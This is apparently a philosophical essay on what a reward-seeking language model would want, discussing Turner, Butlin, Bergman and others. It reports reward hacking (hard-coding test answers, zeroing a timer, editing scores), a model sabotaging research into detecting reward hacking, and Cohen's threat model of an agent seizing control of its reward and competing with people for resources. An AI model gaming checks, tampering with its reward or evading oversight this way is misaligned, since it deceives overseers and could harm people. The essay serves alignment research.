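Turner's main argument starts with the example of going out for pizza with friends. When you take a bite, the taste releases reward in your brain, and a learning process strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite: that it would be fun to see your friends, that the pizza shop was close, and that the slice was near your mouth. None of these thoughts is about reward, so you become more likely to go out for pizza but no more likely to do things for the sake of reward. You would become more likely to act for the sake of reward if you had been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", because the learning process would then have strengthened that thought.

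Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because reward updates cognition. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, and the robot works out that the button changes how it thinks. Pressing the button itself would make the robot more likely to press it again, but nothing in its training has made it want that. It also has a reason to leave the button alone, because if it came to care about the button, it might stop putting rubbish away. This is an argument against the update reading in particular.

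Training selects for models that get a lot of reward, which is an obvious objection to this view. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Fodor made the same point about flies and small dark moving things. Sober's distinction can exclude the redness, which doesn't help produce the reward, but it doesn't favour a desire for reward over a desire to reach the goal. Both desires lead the agent to the goal, so training strengthens both.

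Sam Ringer's *Models Don't Get Reward* illustrates this with CoinRun, a video game in which researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent still went right. Ringer was at first confused that the agent seemed to want the coin in training and the right-hand side afterwards. If reward only selects among behaviours, this is easier to explain, because "go to the coin" and "go right" had worked equally well in training. He concluded that whatever goal a model learns, it won't be to get more reward, because the model never sees the reward.

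That conclusion doesn't make training safe. Ringer described two ways human feedback could still produce deception. Training might reinforce behavior that badly informed raters approved of, as it did with the simulated claw. Or it might produce a model with an internal goal that closely matches the raters' scores, and deceiving them might serve that goal. In the second case, the model's goal is to score well on some internal measure, and we can still ask what it measures.

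### Planners, and models that have read about reward

In 2023, Turner added a note saying that his essay applies only to model-free policy-gradient methods. The training on the median task uses such a method, because it adjusts the weights directly without building a model of how the world responds to actions. AIXI doesn't use such a method. Turner agrees that AIXI would maximise reward, since it is defined to do so, but he thinks it is a poor guide to what real training produces.

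He says the same of proofs that certain algorithms end up maximising reward. One such algorithm, value iteration, repeatedly updates its estimate of how good each situation is, using its estimates for the situations that can follow. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, the algorithm would eventually send the agent to take it. But real agents don't meet the conditions of these proofs. An agent that tried every action at least once, for example, would soon kill itself.

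Critics reply that some systems do aim at reward. A planner, for example, predicts the results of several actions and chooses the one with the best predicted reward. But according to *Reward Function Design*, complex plans generally rely on a learned estimate of reward rather than the true reward function, and the two differ in unfamiliar situations. The plan with the highest estimate may therefore earn less of the reward the designers specified than another plan would.

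A model-free algorithm can also produce a model that responds to reward as a planner would. Suppose a network repeatedly chooses between two levers, only one of which pays out, and receives a record of its past rewards. Its developers train it on many sessions in which the paying lever sometimes changes, then freeze its weights. If the paying lever changes again, the network pulls the old one a few times, gets nothing, and switches. A simple network without the record would keep pulling the old lever. The first network pursues payouts even though a model-free algorithm trained it. But it receives its rewards as input, which a language model writing a median function normally doesn't.

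Pretraining is a more serious problem for Turner's argument. Turner asked why a robot tidying a blue room would think "if I put this away, I'll get reward" any more than "if I put this away, the wall will be blue". That is a good reply for a robot that starts out knowing nothing, but a language model already has the concept of reward from pretraining and has no comparable reason to think about walls. Training can then strengthen its thoughts about reward, as it could with the pizza.

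Turner said in 2022 that he hadn't yet analysed pretraining. In his original essay he also allowed, like Mallen, that a broad range of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward. He has since withdrawn his argument that such thoughts would arise too late to become a model's main motive, and he now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did then. Højmark and colleagues found that later versions of o3 sided more often with the grader, which makes it harder to treat thoughts about reward as only a possibility.

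People don't clearly fail Turner's test. In a footnote, he guesses that most people would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were really hungry. He doesn't equate pleasure with the brain's reward signal, but he takes the example to show that people are at least weakly motivated by how things feel. He also expects intelligent agents to have some desire for reward, but as a secondary motive.

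### Does reward hacking prove him wrong?

By 2025, language models were often caught reward hacking, and people asked Turner whether this meant that reward was their goal after all. He replied that "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. A model might try to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the function that calculates it. Or it might find an unintended way to do well at the task, such as writing a median function that stores the eight expected answers. Turner calls the second kind specification gaming and argues that nearly all known cases are examples of it. In one Anthropic experiment that gradually led a model towards altering its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

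He doesn't think a model's written reasoning settles the matter either. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might only mean that it wants to do well. It might be imitating what it has read about AI, or it might want the reward as a means to something else.

*Confusion around the term reward hacking* divides the term in another way. One category is behaviour that training reinforces because the reward function wrongly scores it highly, and the other is cheating on the task described in the prompt. The two often occur together, but a deployed model can cheat on a customer's tests even when no training software will score the result. So cheating by itself doesn't show that a model is seeking reward.

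Some cases are hard to place in Turner's scheme. One model that had to make a function run as fast as possible changed the timer to always show zero. If the timer only supplies information to the grader, this is specification gaming, like putting a misleading picture in front of a camera. If the timer is part of the grader, the model has tampered with the reward process. The model's motive could be the same in both cases, so the label depends on what we count as part of the reward process.

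Turner has set out what would prove him wrong. Ordinary training, with no instructions or examples that encourage reward-seeking, would have to produce a model that chooses reward over doing the task more than 70% of the time in varied situations. The model would also have to try to influence the reward itself, for example by changing stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. A model that seeks approval through deception could therefore meet this second condition, as could one that edits its score.

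Turner and Ringer expect most models to want things like tidy rooms or working programs, so they say little about what a reward-seeking model would want. But the pizza example suggests an answer. Training strengthens whatever thoughts came before the high-scoring action, so a model that often thought "the grader will like this" would come to want approval, and one that thought "this will be recorded as a 1" would come to want the number. This wouldn't settle the question if the thoughts were ambiguous. A model that just thinks "this will get a high reward" is using a concept from pretraining text, in which "reward" can mean any of the three. The indeterminacy then comes from the concepts the model had before it was rewarded for anything, rather than from its history of rewards.

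### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, starts from people and other animals. If reinforcement learning is a good model of how they act, something in them should correspond to reward, and he thinks it has to meet two demands:

- **The functional demand.** It provides the signals that update what the animal has learned, so it should be simple enough to be innate.
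- **The normative demand.** It is what the animal is ultimately trying to achieve.

In the textbook theory, one number meets both. A common learning rule, temporal-difference learning, calculates an error:

δ = [r + V(s′)] − V(s)

Here V(s) is the learner's estimate of the reward to come from situation s, r is the reward it gets, and s′ is the next situation. Suppose a mouse hears a sound and then receives cheese, with a reward of 1. If it expected nothing before or after the cheese, δ is 1 and its estimate for the sound rises to 1. The next time, δ is 0 and there is nothing more to learn. The mouse learns from reward, and what it learns is an estimate of future reward.

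The online writer paul dfr uses the term "constitutive" interpretation for the view that the reward signal itself constitutes what the agent values. The assumption behind this view is widespread. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) identify three "dogmas" of modern reinforcement learning, one of which is Sutton's idea that every goal amounts to maximising reward.

De Font-Reaulx finds it hard to identify anything in people that both drives learning and is what we want. Innate signals from food, sex and injury are simple enough to drive learning. But if they were all we wanted, love and science would only be means of producing them, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that triggered them. Adult goals, such as proving a famous mathematical conjecture, are better candidates for what we want. They don't work like the innate signal from eating, though, and we seem to acquire them by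 learning, which already requires something to aim at.

His solution separates the two jobs. Reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, and the mind tries to maximise that quantity. He compares this to vision, where light on the retina changes our estimate of how far away something is, but the estimate is about the distance, not the light. In the terms of the frog debate, he gives desire a distal content.

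It follows that a rational agent wouldn't tamper with its own reward, because doing so would only produce misleading evidence. Suppose a model wants its median function to be correct, thinks there is a 50% chance that it is, and knows that the grader passes 90% of correct functions and 10% of incorrect ones. Then:

- After an honest pass, P(correct | score of 1) = 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9.
- If the model set the score to 1 itself, P(correct | score of 1) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, because the score would be 1 whether or not the function was correct.

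Tampering with its reward leaves the model just as unsure about what is valuable. De Font-Reaulx adds that an agent that doubts the accuracy of its signals has reason to avoid irreversible actions, since later evidence may show that it was wrong.

On this theory, a reward-seeking model would use the grader and the score as sources of information and want neither for its own sake. Like the model that wants informed approval, it would welcome a more accurate grader. But it wouldn't need anyone to approve of its work, as long as the work had whatever value the grader was supposed to detect.

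But which hidden quantity is it? Standard learning rules still work when the signal is noisy, at least in simple settings, provided that it is right on average:

E[signal | what happened] = basic value of what happened

De Font-Reaulx points out that learning fails if the signal is systematically misleading, as when an animal's basic value is healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar. An observer could also say that the animal wants sugar and the signal is accurate. Likewise, a model trained on eight weak tests might want correct programs and have misleading evidence about them, or it might just want to pass the tests.

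De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as the quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. His example is Kurt, who tries to maximise holiness. We can explain what Kurt does even if nothing in the world is holy. De Font-Reaulx treats what would make Kurt's estimates accurate as a further question. The frog example raises the same question, so evidentialism replaces a choice between three links in the reward process with a choice between hidden quantities, of which there may be many more than three.

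It is also unclear whether the theory applies to ordinary language models, which normally don't see their scores. Even if developers showed a model its scores between tasks, the theory would apply only if the model treated them as evidence, and the usual training algorithm doesn't require that.

### Goals that come from learning

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, asks which trained systems have goals. He compares AlexNet, which labels pictures, with DQN, which learned to play Atari games. In training, AlexNet received the right label after every guess, and its guesses didn't affect which picture came next. DQN received only the game's score, and its moves affected what happened next. A move that earned nothing might be needed to reach a position where high scores were possible, and DQN's learning algorithm credited that move for the later scores.

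We can therefore explain one of DQN's moves by how such moves contribute to reward over a whole episode. Butlin argues that this kind of explanation supports attributing a goal to the whole system, while AlexNet only has a function, as a heart does. DQN keeps its goal after its developers stop training it, because its training history still explains its moves.

Pretraining doesn't give a language model goals in this sense, since its predictions don't affect the text it sees next. Reinforcement learning on the median task seems to give it goals, because each word the model writes becomes part of its input for the next, and the score depends on the whole program. However, this depends on what we count as an action. Butlin denies that a system has goals if it only learns which of several slot machines pays best, because its choices don't change its situation. If we treat the whole program as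 one action, the median task is much like choosing between slot machines.

On Butlin's account, the goal is more reward over the episode, which is closest to the stored-number reading. But he warns that he isn't describing what it is to have a goal in mind. The CoinRun agent could have this goal and fail at it by running away from the coin, even if it had no concept of reward. So Butlin can agree with Turner about what models think and want. His account gives a standard for judging a model's behaviour without identifying the content of its desires. It also leaves open whether the relevant number is the total score, the return on an action or the advantage.

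According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Timothy Schroeder holds that an organism desires something if it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning. He later developed the theory with Nomy Arpaly, and they hold that neither an urge to act nor a feeling of pleasure is essential to desire (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *In Praise of Desire*). One odd result is that a creature could desire sunny days without enjoying them or ever being moved to do anything about the weather. Tan's *Can machines have desires?* argues that the theory makes it much less strange to say that machines have desires.

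It is less clear which machine would have these desires. The developer's software carries out the reward-based learning, so a language model alone would get no desires from it. If we count the model, the grader and the training software as one system, it does use the grader's verdict that a program passed as a representation that drives learning. The system then desires a program that passes, and the stored score is only the learning signal, like a burst of dopamine in the brain. This resembles the approval reading, but the desire belongs to the whole training system and disappears when training stops.

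Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, discusses Arpaly and Schroeder's example of Juan, who is learning to dance. He takes a step, his partner smiles, and his brain releases a learning signal. He wanted the smile in some sense, but plausibly only because it signified his partner's approval, which he wanted for its own sake. If smiles, approval and smooth dancing always occurred together, the learning signal wouldn't show which of them he wanted. We would also need to know what the representation that triggered the signal was about, and Schroeder's theory of desire leaves that to a theory of representation.

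Pober thinks desires depend on the reward the brain expects, not the reward it receives. He imagines a man, Homer, who loved Milky Way bars as a child and buys one years later. His mouth waters as he unwraps it, but it turns out to be far too sweet. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, Homer didn't want the bar, because it produced no reward. Pober says he did want it, because his reward system predicted a reward.

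On Pober's theory, the component that predicts reward in some training systems would be a natural place to look for a desire. But this component learns from stored scores that nearly always match the grader's verdicts. When it predicts a 1 for a half-written median function, we could equally well describe it as predicting that the grader will pass the program.

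## The view that there is no fact about which one it wants

If we can describe a component equally well as predicting a pass or as predicting a high score, perhaps neither description is the single correct one. The indeterminacy thesis similarly holds that a reward-seeking model wants something in the reward process, but that no fact determines whether it wants the approval, the stored number or the update.

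For the thesis to hold, three kinds of fact must all fail to pick out a single target:

- **History.** Nearly everything that training reinforced had the grader's approval and a high score as well.
- **Internal structure.** Nothing inside the model ties the desire to one link. The model may represent the verdict and the score separately, for example, while its desire involves only a general idea of doing well.
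- **Dispositions.** What the model would do if the links came apart doesn't consistently favour one of them. It might edit its score when the prompt mentions "reward" and leave it alone when the prompt mentions "the reviewer".

An ambiguous training history may not be enough to show that there is no fact about whether a model wants approval or a higher score. If a model would always give up approval for a higher score, most people would say that it wants the score, whatever happened in training. Someone who thinks that only training history determines what a model wants would disagree, and could conclude from the ambiguous history alone that there is no such fact.

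A more radical view is that there is no objective fact about goals in general. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that researchers cannot measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or from a model's inner states. Under the more modest indeterminacy thesis, the model does want something, and there are only a few candidates for what it wants.

### Bergman's case for accepting indeterminacy

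Most philosophers think a theory of content is worse if it leaves the frog's cell with several possible contents. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, argues that such a theory may be describing the frog correctly.

Bergman starts from the disagreement among philosophers. Millikan and Neander have different theories, and they also disagree about which answer a good theory should give for the frog, so neither can test a theory against an agreed answer. Appealing to intuition doesn't help, because their intuitions differ, and neither does asking what content is for, since they disagree about that too. Yet nobody proposes that the frog's cell represents airgun pellets or distant helicopters. Bergman thinks the best explanation is that the cell has several contents and each side has noticed a different one. The only remaining dispute is which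 of them to call "the content", and he gives all of them that name.

The debate about reward looks similar. Millikan's theory gives some support to approval as what the model wants, Sober's distinction to the stored number, and Mallen's causal graph to the update. But the argument from disagreement is weaker here. Philosophers have argued about the frog for decades while knowing most of the relevant biology, whereas researchers have only begun to examine reward-seeking models and may disagree because they lack evidence.

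Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, defines the idea more exactly. A theory of content gives a condition that a state must meet to have each possible content. The theory is indeterminate if some state meets the conditions for at least two contents, and the set of contents whose conditions it meets is the state's "indeterminacy profile". For a reward-seeking model, the profile might be:

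{the grader approves, the stored score is high, the update reinforces the behaviour}

The profile has limits. It would leave out a high number in an unread log, which did nothing to reinforce the model's behaviour.

### The comparison with vagueness

Bergman's 2021 paper compares the frog's cell with vague words. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, but "bald" is still a useful word, and it would be wrong to call a man with a full head of hair bald.

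Bergman contrasts the frog's indeterminacy with a puzzle from Saul Kripke. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Their past answers fit the rule for addition, but they also fit a rule that matches addition for those numbers and gives different answers for larger ones. If past use alone determines what they mean by "plus", any answer to a sum with larger numbers is as good as any other. Unlimited indeterminacy of this kind would destroy meaning, but Bergman thinks the frog's indeterminacy is limited, like the vagueness of "bald". A talking frog that heard a sentence meaning something between "there is a fly over there" and "there is a small dark moving thing over there" could still use it to find food. Similarly, a model with an indeterminate desire could still decide how to write a median function, because honestly passing the tests is a good way to get approval, a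 high score and reinforcement.

By 2024 Bergman had come to doubt the comparison. If "tall" worked as the frog's cell does, the sentence "my mother is tall" would have a set of exact contents, such as "at least 179.9 cm", "at least 180.0 cm" and "at least 180.1 cm". The set would need a lowest and a highest member, which would give "tall" the sharp boundaries it seems to lack. Treating the set itself as indeterminate doesn't help, because a word that met the conditions for both {P, Q} and {Q, R} would meet the conditions for P, Q and R, and so would have the single set {P, Q, R}.

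He now leans towards Millikan's account, on which we can call someone "tall" if their height is usefully close to that of a clearly tall person. "Usefully close" is vague, so for any exact height it may be unclear whether "tall" meets the condition for having that content. The frog's cell, by contrast, clearly meets the conditions for having several different contents at once.

This removes a familiar precedent for indeterminate content, but it doesn't affect the argument from disagreement. The comparison was never close for reward anyway, because approval, a stored number and a change to the weights are different things rather than points on a scale.

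### Two tests for an indeterminate theory

Bergman proposes to judge indeterminate theories by the same two tests as any other theory of content:

- **Theoretical adequacy.** Does the theory let content do its work? He lists three jobs. Content should set a standard that a state can fail to meet, make sense of the behaviour the state produces, and tell us what the state indicates.
- **Extensional adequacy.** Does the theory account for the contents that people actually attribute?

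On the first test, he argues that a state with several contents must meet several standards. A frog that snaps at a pellet is right that something small and dark is moving but wrong that it is food. We learn more about the frog from all the contents together than from any one of them.

The thesis is harder to apply to desires. Desires don't indicate anything, since wanting rain is not a sign of rain, so they don't do the third job. A desire with several contents can still have several standards, and a model that edited its failing score would meet two of the three. The problem is the second job, explaining action. Bergman says that the contents in a profile must complement one another, as "insect" and "small dark thing" do. The three candidates for the model's desire complement one another in ordinary training but recommend different actions when the model could edit its score. A perception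 can be partly accurate, but the model must either edit the score or leave it alone, and an indeterminate desire doesn't explain which it does. Someone who accepts the thesis has to say that something else, such as a habit or the wording of the prompt, explains the choice.

An indeterminate theory does better on the second test, because people attribute different desires to the same model. Bergman borrows an idea from the philosopher Frances Egan, that researchers choose which content to assign to a desire according to what they are trying to explain. Someone studying flattery might say that a model wants approval, while someone studying edits to test files might say that it wants a high score. If the desire has both contents, both researchers are partly right.

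### Do more complicated minds have more definite desires?

Bergman thinks that human beliefs have definite contents even if the frog's states don't, because people can reach a belief in many ways and use it for many purposes.

He applies Dretske's argument about learning to a frog that has learned not to snap at a small dark thing when it has just heard the pop of an airgun. If the frog's cell represented small dark moving things, this learning would have made the cell less accurate. It makes more sense to say that the cell represented flies, or food, all along, which rules out the candidates closest to the senses. The many uses of a belief rule out the candidates closest to action, because the content can't be whatever makes one particular action succeed. The remaining candidate is the condition that helps with every use. If someone believes there is milk in the fridge, almost anything they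 do with that belief will go better if there is milk in the fridge.

Bergman calls this argument impressionistic and admits he has not considered desires. The argument probably does hold for many of a language model's beliefs. A model can learn that its function failed from a test report, an error message or a user's complaint, and use this to fix the code or explain the problem. It can separately consider whether someone miscopied the score.

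Its desires are less secure. Suppose that training includes the median function, an essay that another model marks, and a mathematics problem with an answer key:

| Candidate for what the model wants | Median function | Essay | Mathematics problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program passes its tests | Yes | No | No |
| The answer matches the key | No | No | Yes |
| The grader approves | Yes | Yes | Yes |
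| The stored score is high | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The update reinforces the behaviour | Yes, unless every attempt succeeds | Yes, unless every attempt scores the same | Yes, unless every attempt succeeds |

Each entry shows whether the candidate was part of the model's successes on that task. The variety of tasks rules out the narrow candidates but leaves the three in dispute. So the argument that makes the frog's state more definite doesn't do the same for the model's goal.

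Definite beliefs might still indirectly help determine what the model wants. If the model has a definite concept of the stored score and its desire uses that concept, then it wants the stored score. But the desire might use a looser concept, such as "reward" or "doing well", and even a precise concept of the score doesn't settle whose score the model wants to be high.

### Whose reward, and over what period

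A runner in lane four who wants to win has a different desire from a spectator who wants the runner in lane four to win. If the runner moved to lane five, she would want the runner in lane five to win. Philosophers call a desire like hers indexical, because what would satisfy it depends on who has it.

What "I" refers to is much less clear for a language model. Suppose four copies of a model attempt the median function and one of them wants "my reward" to be high. That could mean the reward for this attempt, for anything that runs on the same weights, or for the character the model plays. The desire might also not be indexical at all, in which case the copy wants rewards to be high wherever they occur. Carlsmith's reward-on-the-episode seeker cares only about the present episode, but he defined it that way and did not claim to have found this in models.

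A LessWrong essay, *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, describes training in which a model's behaviour would depend on which reward it wanted. After the median task, a developer might start a separate episode and reward the model for honestly reporting whether it cheated. A model that wanted only the reward for the second episode would confess. A model that wanted reward for every episode run on its weights might keep quiet, because the developer could use the confession to fix the tests. Training would then favour the narrower desire. If episodes never affect one another, as is usual at present, training may not favour either.

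The essay tentatively gives a 55% chance that a reward-seeking model in the near future would care only about the current episode, and a 45% chance that it would care about a wider class. Some evidence points towards the wider class. Pretraining text usually refers to an AI system by name, as if it were one individual, and developers train their models to have a consistent character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, suggest that talking to an assistant is like talking to a character in a story that the model is writing, and many copies of a model can play the same character. But Claude Opus 4.6 has sometimes expressed concern about a conversation ending, which suggests that it partly identifies with the single run.

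Meinke argues that some models already value reward beyond the present run. One model that had learned to reward hack also sabotaged research into detecting reward hacking, which he takes as mild evidence that it wanted future copies to get reward easily. He also points to training in which a model gives parts of a task to copies of itself, or continues from a summary when a conversation gets too long. A model that identified with its other runs would do well at such tasks. He accepts that training copies to compete with one another could discourage such identification.

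What a model counts as itself may also depend on what people tell it. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) found that this affects which interventions a model resists and whether it prefers to have more copies of itself. A model's "my reward" could still have a definite meaning in each conversation, as long as something in the conversation supplied one. Similarly, who "I" refers to depends on who says it, but the word usually has a definite reference each time it is used.

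There is also a question about the period over which the model wants reward. Training often limits a model to a certain number of steps, and Carlsmith pointed out that it is unclear how a model would translate such a limit into hours or days. Mallen adds, in his Redwood Research essay, that an episode doesn't have to be a single conversation, and that a model might come to treat its whole deployment as one episode. Even the reward for a single attempt can change. If an auditor corrects scores a month later, a model that wants a high score for its median function might want that score to be high today or after the audit.

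Three links in the reward process, three possible owners of the reward (this run, this model or any model) and two periods already give 18 candidates for what the model wants. A model might have a definite desire in one respect and not in another. For instance, it might clearly want the stored number rather than approval, with no fact about whether other copies' numbers count.

### Could the word "reward" settle it?

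People often use words whose meanings they couldn't explain. Many can't tell an elm from a beech, but if they call an elm a beech, they have said something false. Hilary Putnam used this example to argue that when they say "beech", the word means whatever experts use it to mean. *Technohybridism* (2026) credits Putnam and Tyler Burge with the view that what an expression means depends partly on a community's practices. A model's word "reward" might get a definite meaning from human speakers in the same way, even if nothing in the model's own history of rewards gives it one.

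Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that speakers can inherit the meaning of a word from the people they learned it from. They imagine Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is a sentence that wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel, because he learned the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would not be referring to anyone, since they have no such connection to Peano. A language model does have one, because it learned the name from the writing of people who use it to refer to him.

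Not everyone agrees that a model is enough like Luke. Kripke held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that language models can't have such intentions, and concludes that when a model writes that a bat is a mammal that can fly, there is no fact about whether "bat" means the animal or the sports equipment. One reason it gives is that a model encodes "bat" the same way in both cases, but this is true only of the first step. The model's later calculations depend on the surrounding words, and Rhee (2026) points out in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that models can distinguish Paris, France from Paris, Texas.

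Mandelkern and Linzen think a very undemanding intention, of the kind even a young child has, might be enough, and they leave open whether models have it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) suggests that a causal link to human speech may not be enough unless the model has also acquired suitable functions through learning or selection. That would make the history of training relevant again.

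Even if a model inherits the meaning of "reward", that meaning may be ambiguous, since people use the word for all three candidates. Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, which could make the meanings of its words much less determinate than ours. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, whose *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) applies Kripke's approach to AI, propose that a system's term refers to the dominant source of the information associated with that term. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* objects that a common name such as "Muhammad" may have no dominant source, and the same could be true of "reward".

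Perhaps a model should defer to experts in reinforcement learning about what counts as reward, as we defer to botanists about what counts as a beech. Those experts usually define reward as a number, which would favour the stored-number reading. But Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. On their view, rewards are more like the words of a language, and they express a preference for some ways of behaving over others. Multiplying every final score by 4 and adding 3 would change a pass from 1 to 7 and a failure from 0 to 3 without changing the preference.

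If we extend this idea to the model's desires, wanting approval and wanting a high score would be the same goal wherever they ranked the available actions the same way, much as an active sentence and its passive version report the same event. They would become different goals only when the model had more options, such as editing its score. So deferring to these experts would not necessarily give the model a definite desire for the stored number.

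### A model that thinks about the difference

The model might settle the matter itself. Suppose its median function fails and it notices that it could change the score. If it concluded on reflection that a score it had written itself would be worthless without the grader's approval, and acted on that conclusion in similar cases, it would have a fairly definite desire for approval.

This would not show that it had wanted approval all along. If its history, structure and dispositions had favoured no candidate, its reasoning would have created the preference. Another copy might have reached the opposite conclusion. The preference might not last either. A deployed model's weights normally stay the same during a conversation, so the next copy would start without the decision unless the first had left it a note or further training had reinforced it.

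Mallen doubts that reflection would preserve the desire for reward. In his Redwood Research essay, he argues that concepts such as "reward" apply poorly in many situations, such as when an AI has full control of the reward process. Such a model could give itself any score it liked, so its score would no longer measure how well it had done. It could also choose its own updates, or none. Mallen expects more powerful AI systems that consider a wider range of actions to rely less on these concepts. He also thinks that a model with even a slight interest in the distant future might end up acting mainly on that interest, because a desire for reward now gives it little reason to preserve the same desire for later.

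Reflection might also change whose reward the model wants. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* speculates that a model might come to see the boundary between episodes as arbitrary and begin to care about other episodes too. In each of these cases the model could end up with a definite goal, but we couldn't tell from that goal which reading had been true before.

### No definite target, or all three at once

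A model that doesn't want one link rather than another might want all of them together. That would still be a definite desire, just as wanting a wedding with both families present is a definite desire even though it has several parts.

A model that wants the bundle might want all three links together, be content with any one of them, or have three separate desires that it weighs against one another. In the table, the other attempts fail except in the second row.

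| What happens | Wants all three together | Wants any one of them | Has three separate desires | Has one indeterminate desire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An honest pass | Satisfied | Satisfied | All satisfied | Satisfied on every reading |
| An honest pass, and every other attempt passes too | Not satisfied | Satisfied | Two satisfied | Satisfied on two readings |
| An honest pass, but a fault changes the score to 0 before the update | Not satisfied | Satisfied | One satisfied | Satisfied on one reading |
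| A failure, but the model changes the score to 1 before the update | Not satisfied | Satisfied | Two satisfied | Satisfied on two readings |

Having three separate desires differs from having a single indeterminate one, although the last two columns look alike, especially on Bergman's view that an indeterminate state has several contents. A model with three separate desires could lose one and keep the others. It would also have some way of trading them off, so there would be a fact about whether it preferred approval without a high score to a high score without approval. A model with a single indeterminate desire has nothing to trade off, and satisfying two readings of that desire instead of one doesn't make an outcome better.

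A model that wanted all three together would have a reason to prevent any of them from occurring without the others, for instance by reporting a fault that turned passes into zeros. A model with an indeterminate desire would have a similar reason, since only an honest pass that the update reinforces satisfies every reading of that desire. The two models differ once the function has failed and all they can do is edit the score. The first would gain nothing by editing it, while for the second there is no fact about whether editing it would get the model what it wants.

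## Can training data settle which one the model wants?

In most training episodes, the model either succeeds and is scored as passing or fails and is scored as failing, which fits every reading of what it wants. A developer could try to settle the matter by adding episodes in which the grader's approval and the stored score differ. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) considered an agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes, and concluded that no observation could rule out the reward signal itself as the goal. Their argument suggests that the added episodes would not settle the matter.

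### The magic box

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that is always an accurate measure of how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The designers want the agent to improve the world, but nobody knows how to write that goal into its code, so it has to work out from experience what its reward depends on.

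After a while, two hypotheses explain its experience equally well:

- **Distal hypothesis.** The reward is the number on the box.
- **Proximal hypothesis.** The reward is the number that the camera sees.

Cohen took these names from the problem of distal content, which also arises for the frog's cell. Unlike the frog, the agent can do an experiment by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.4. If it then receives a reward of 1, the distal hypothesis is false.

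No experiment can come out the other way, because the box affects the reward only through the camera:

P(reward received | number on the box and number the camera sees) = P(reward received | number the camera sees)

The designers could try to correct the agent by pressing a button that marks the reward from the paper as a mistake. But the agent could then adopt the slightly longer hypothesis that the reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone presses the button. This fits everything it has observed, including the button. Cohen thinks designers might be able to add enough of these complications that the agent never considers the proximal hypothesis, but he treats this as a question for research.

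### From the signal to taking over the world

The argument's conclusion about what the agent would do depends on six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, so it understands the value of finding out which hypothesis is right.
3. It doesn't start out thinking that the distal hypothesis is far more likely than the proximal one.
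4. Testing the hypotheses costs it little.
5. Some of the actions open to it would give it control over its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable opponent if winning is possible.

If all six hold, the agent tests the hypotheses, rejects the distal one, and tries to control what the camera sees for as long as possible. Putting a piece of paper in front of the camera wouldn't be enough, because people would notice and switch the agent off. Editing its own memory would work only if it could also stop people from undoing the edit. People might use advanced AI systems as guards, but Cohen expects the agent to win them over by offering to secure their rewards too.

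The agent would also never finish protecting its reward. If it had a one-in-a-million chance of losing the reward, it would use more resources to reduce that chance to one in ten million. In an article republished by The Decoder, the paper's authors write that extra energy could always reduce the risk of asteroids, cosmic rays or people damaging the camera. The agent would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth, including the energy they need to grow food.

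### How well the assumptions fit language models

Language models can form hypotheses about graders, as o3 did when it considered what hidden tests "they" might run. But the agent in the paper forms its hypotheses to explain rewards it has received, and a language model normally receives none.

Even an agent that sees its rewards may not learn from them. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an experiment in which an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. During training, it could follow an expert bot that took the right route. The experimenters then replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong route. The agent kept following the bot and received repeated negative rewards, even though its observations included the rewards.

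Cohen replies that ignoring such evidence limits how capable an agent can become. He imagines an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another. To do well, it has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing. He doubts that an agent could get far more reward than a person unless it was trying to.

The closest equivalent for a language model may be text in its conversation. A coding agent, for example, often runs the visible tests, reads the report and revises its program. If it treated the report as evidence of its goal, Cohen's argument would give it a reason to interfere with it. But the report is neither the grader's final verdict nor the stored score, so the argument as it stands wouldn't support any of the three readings.

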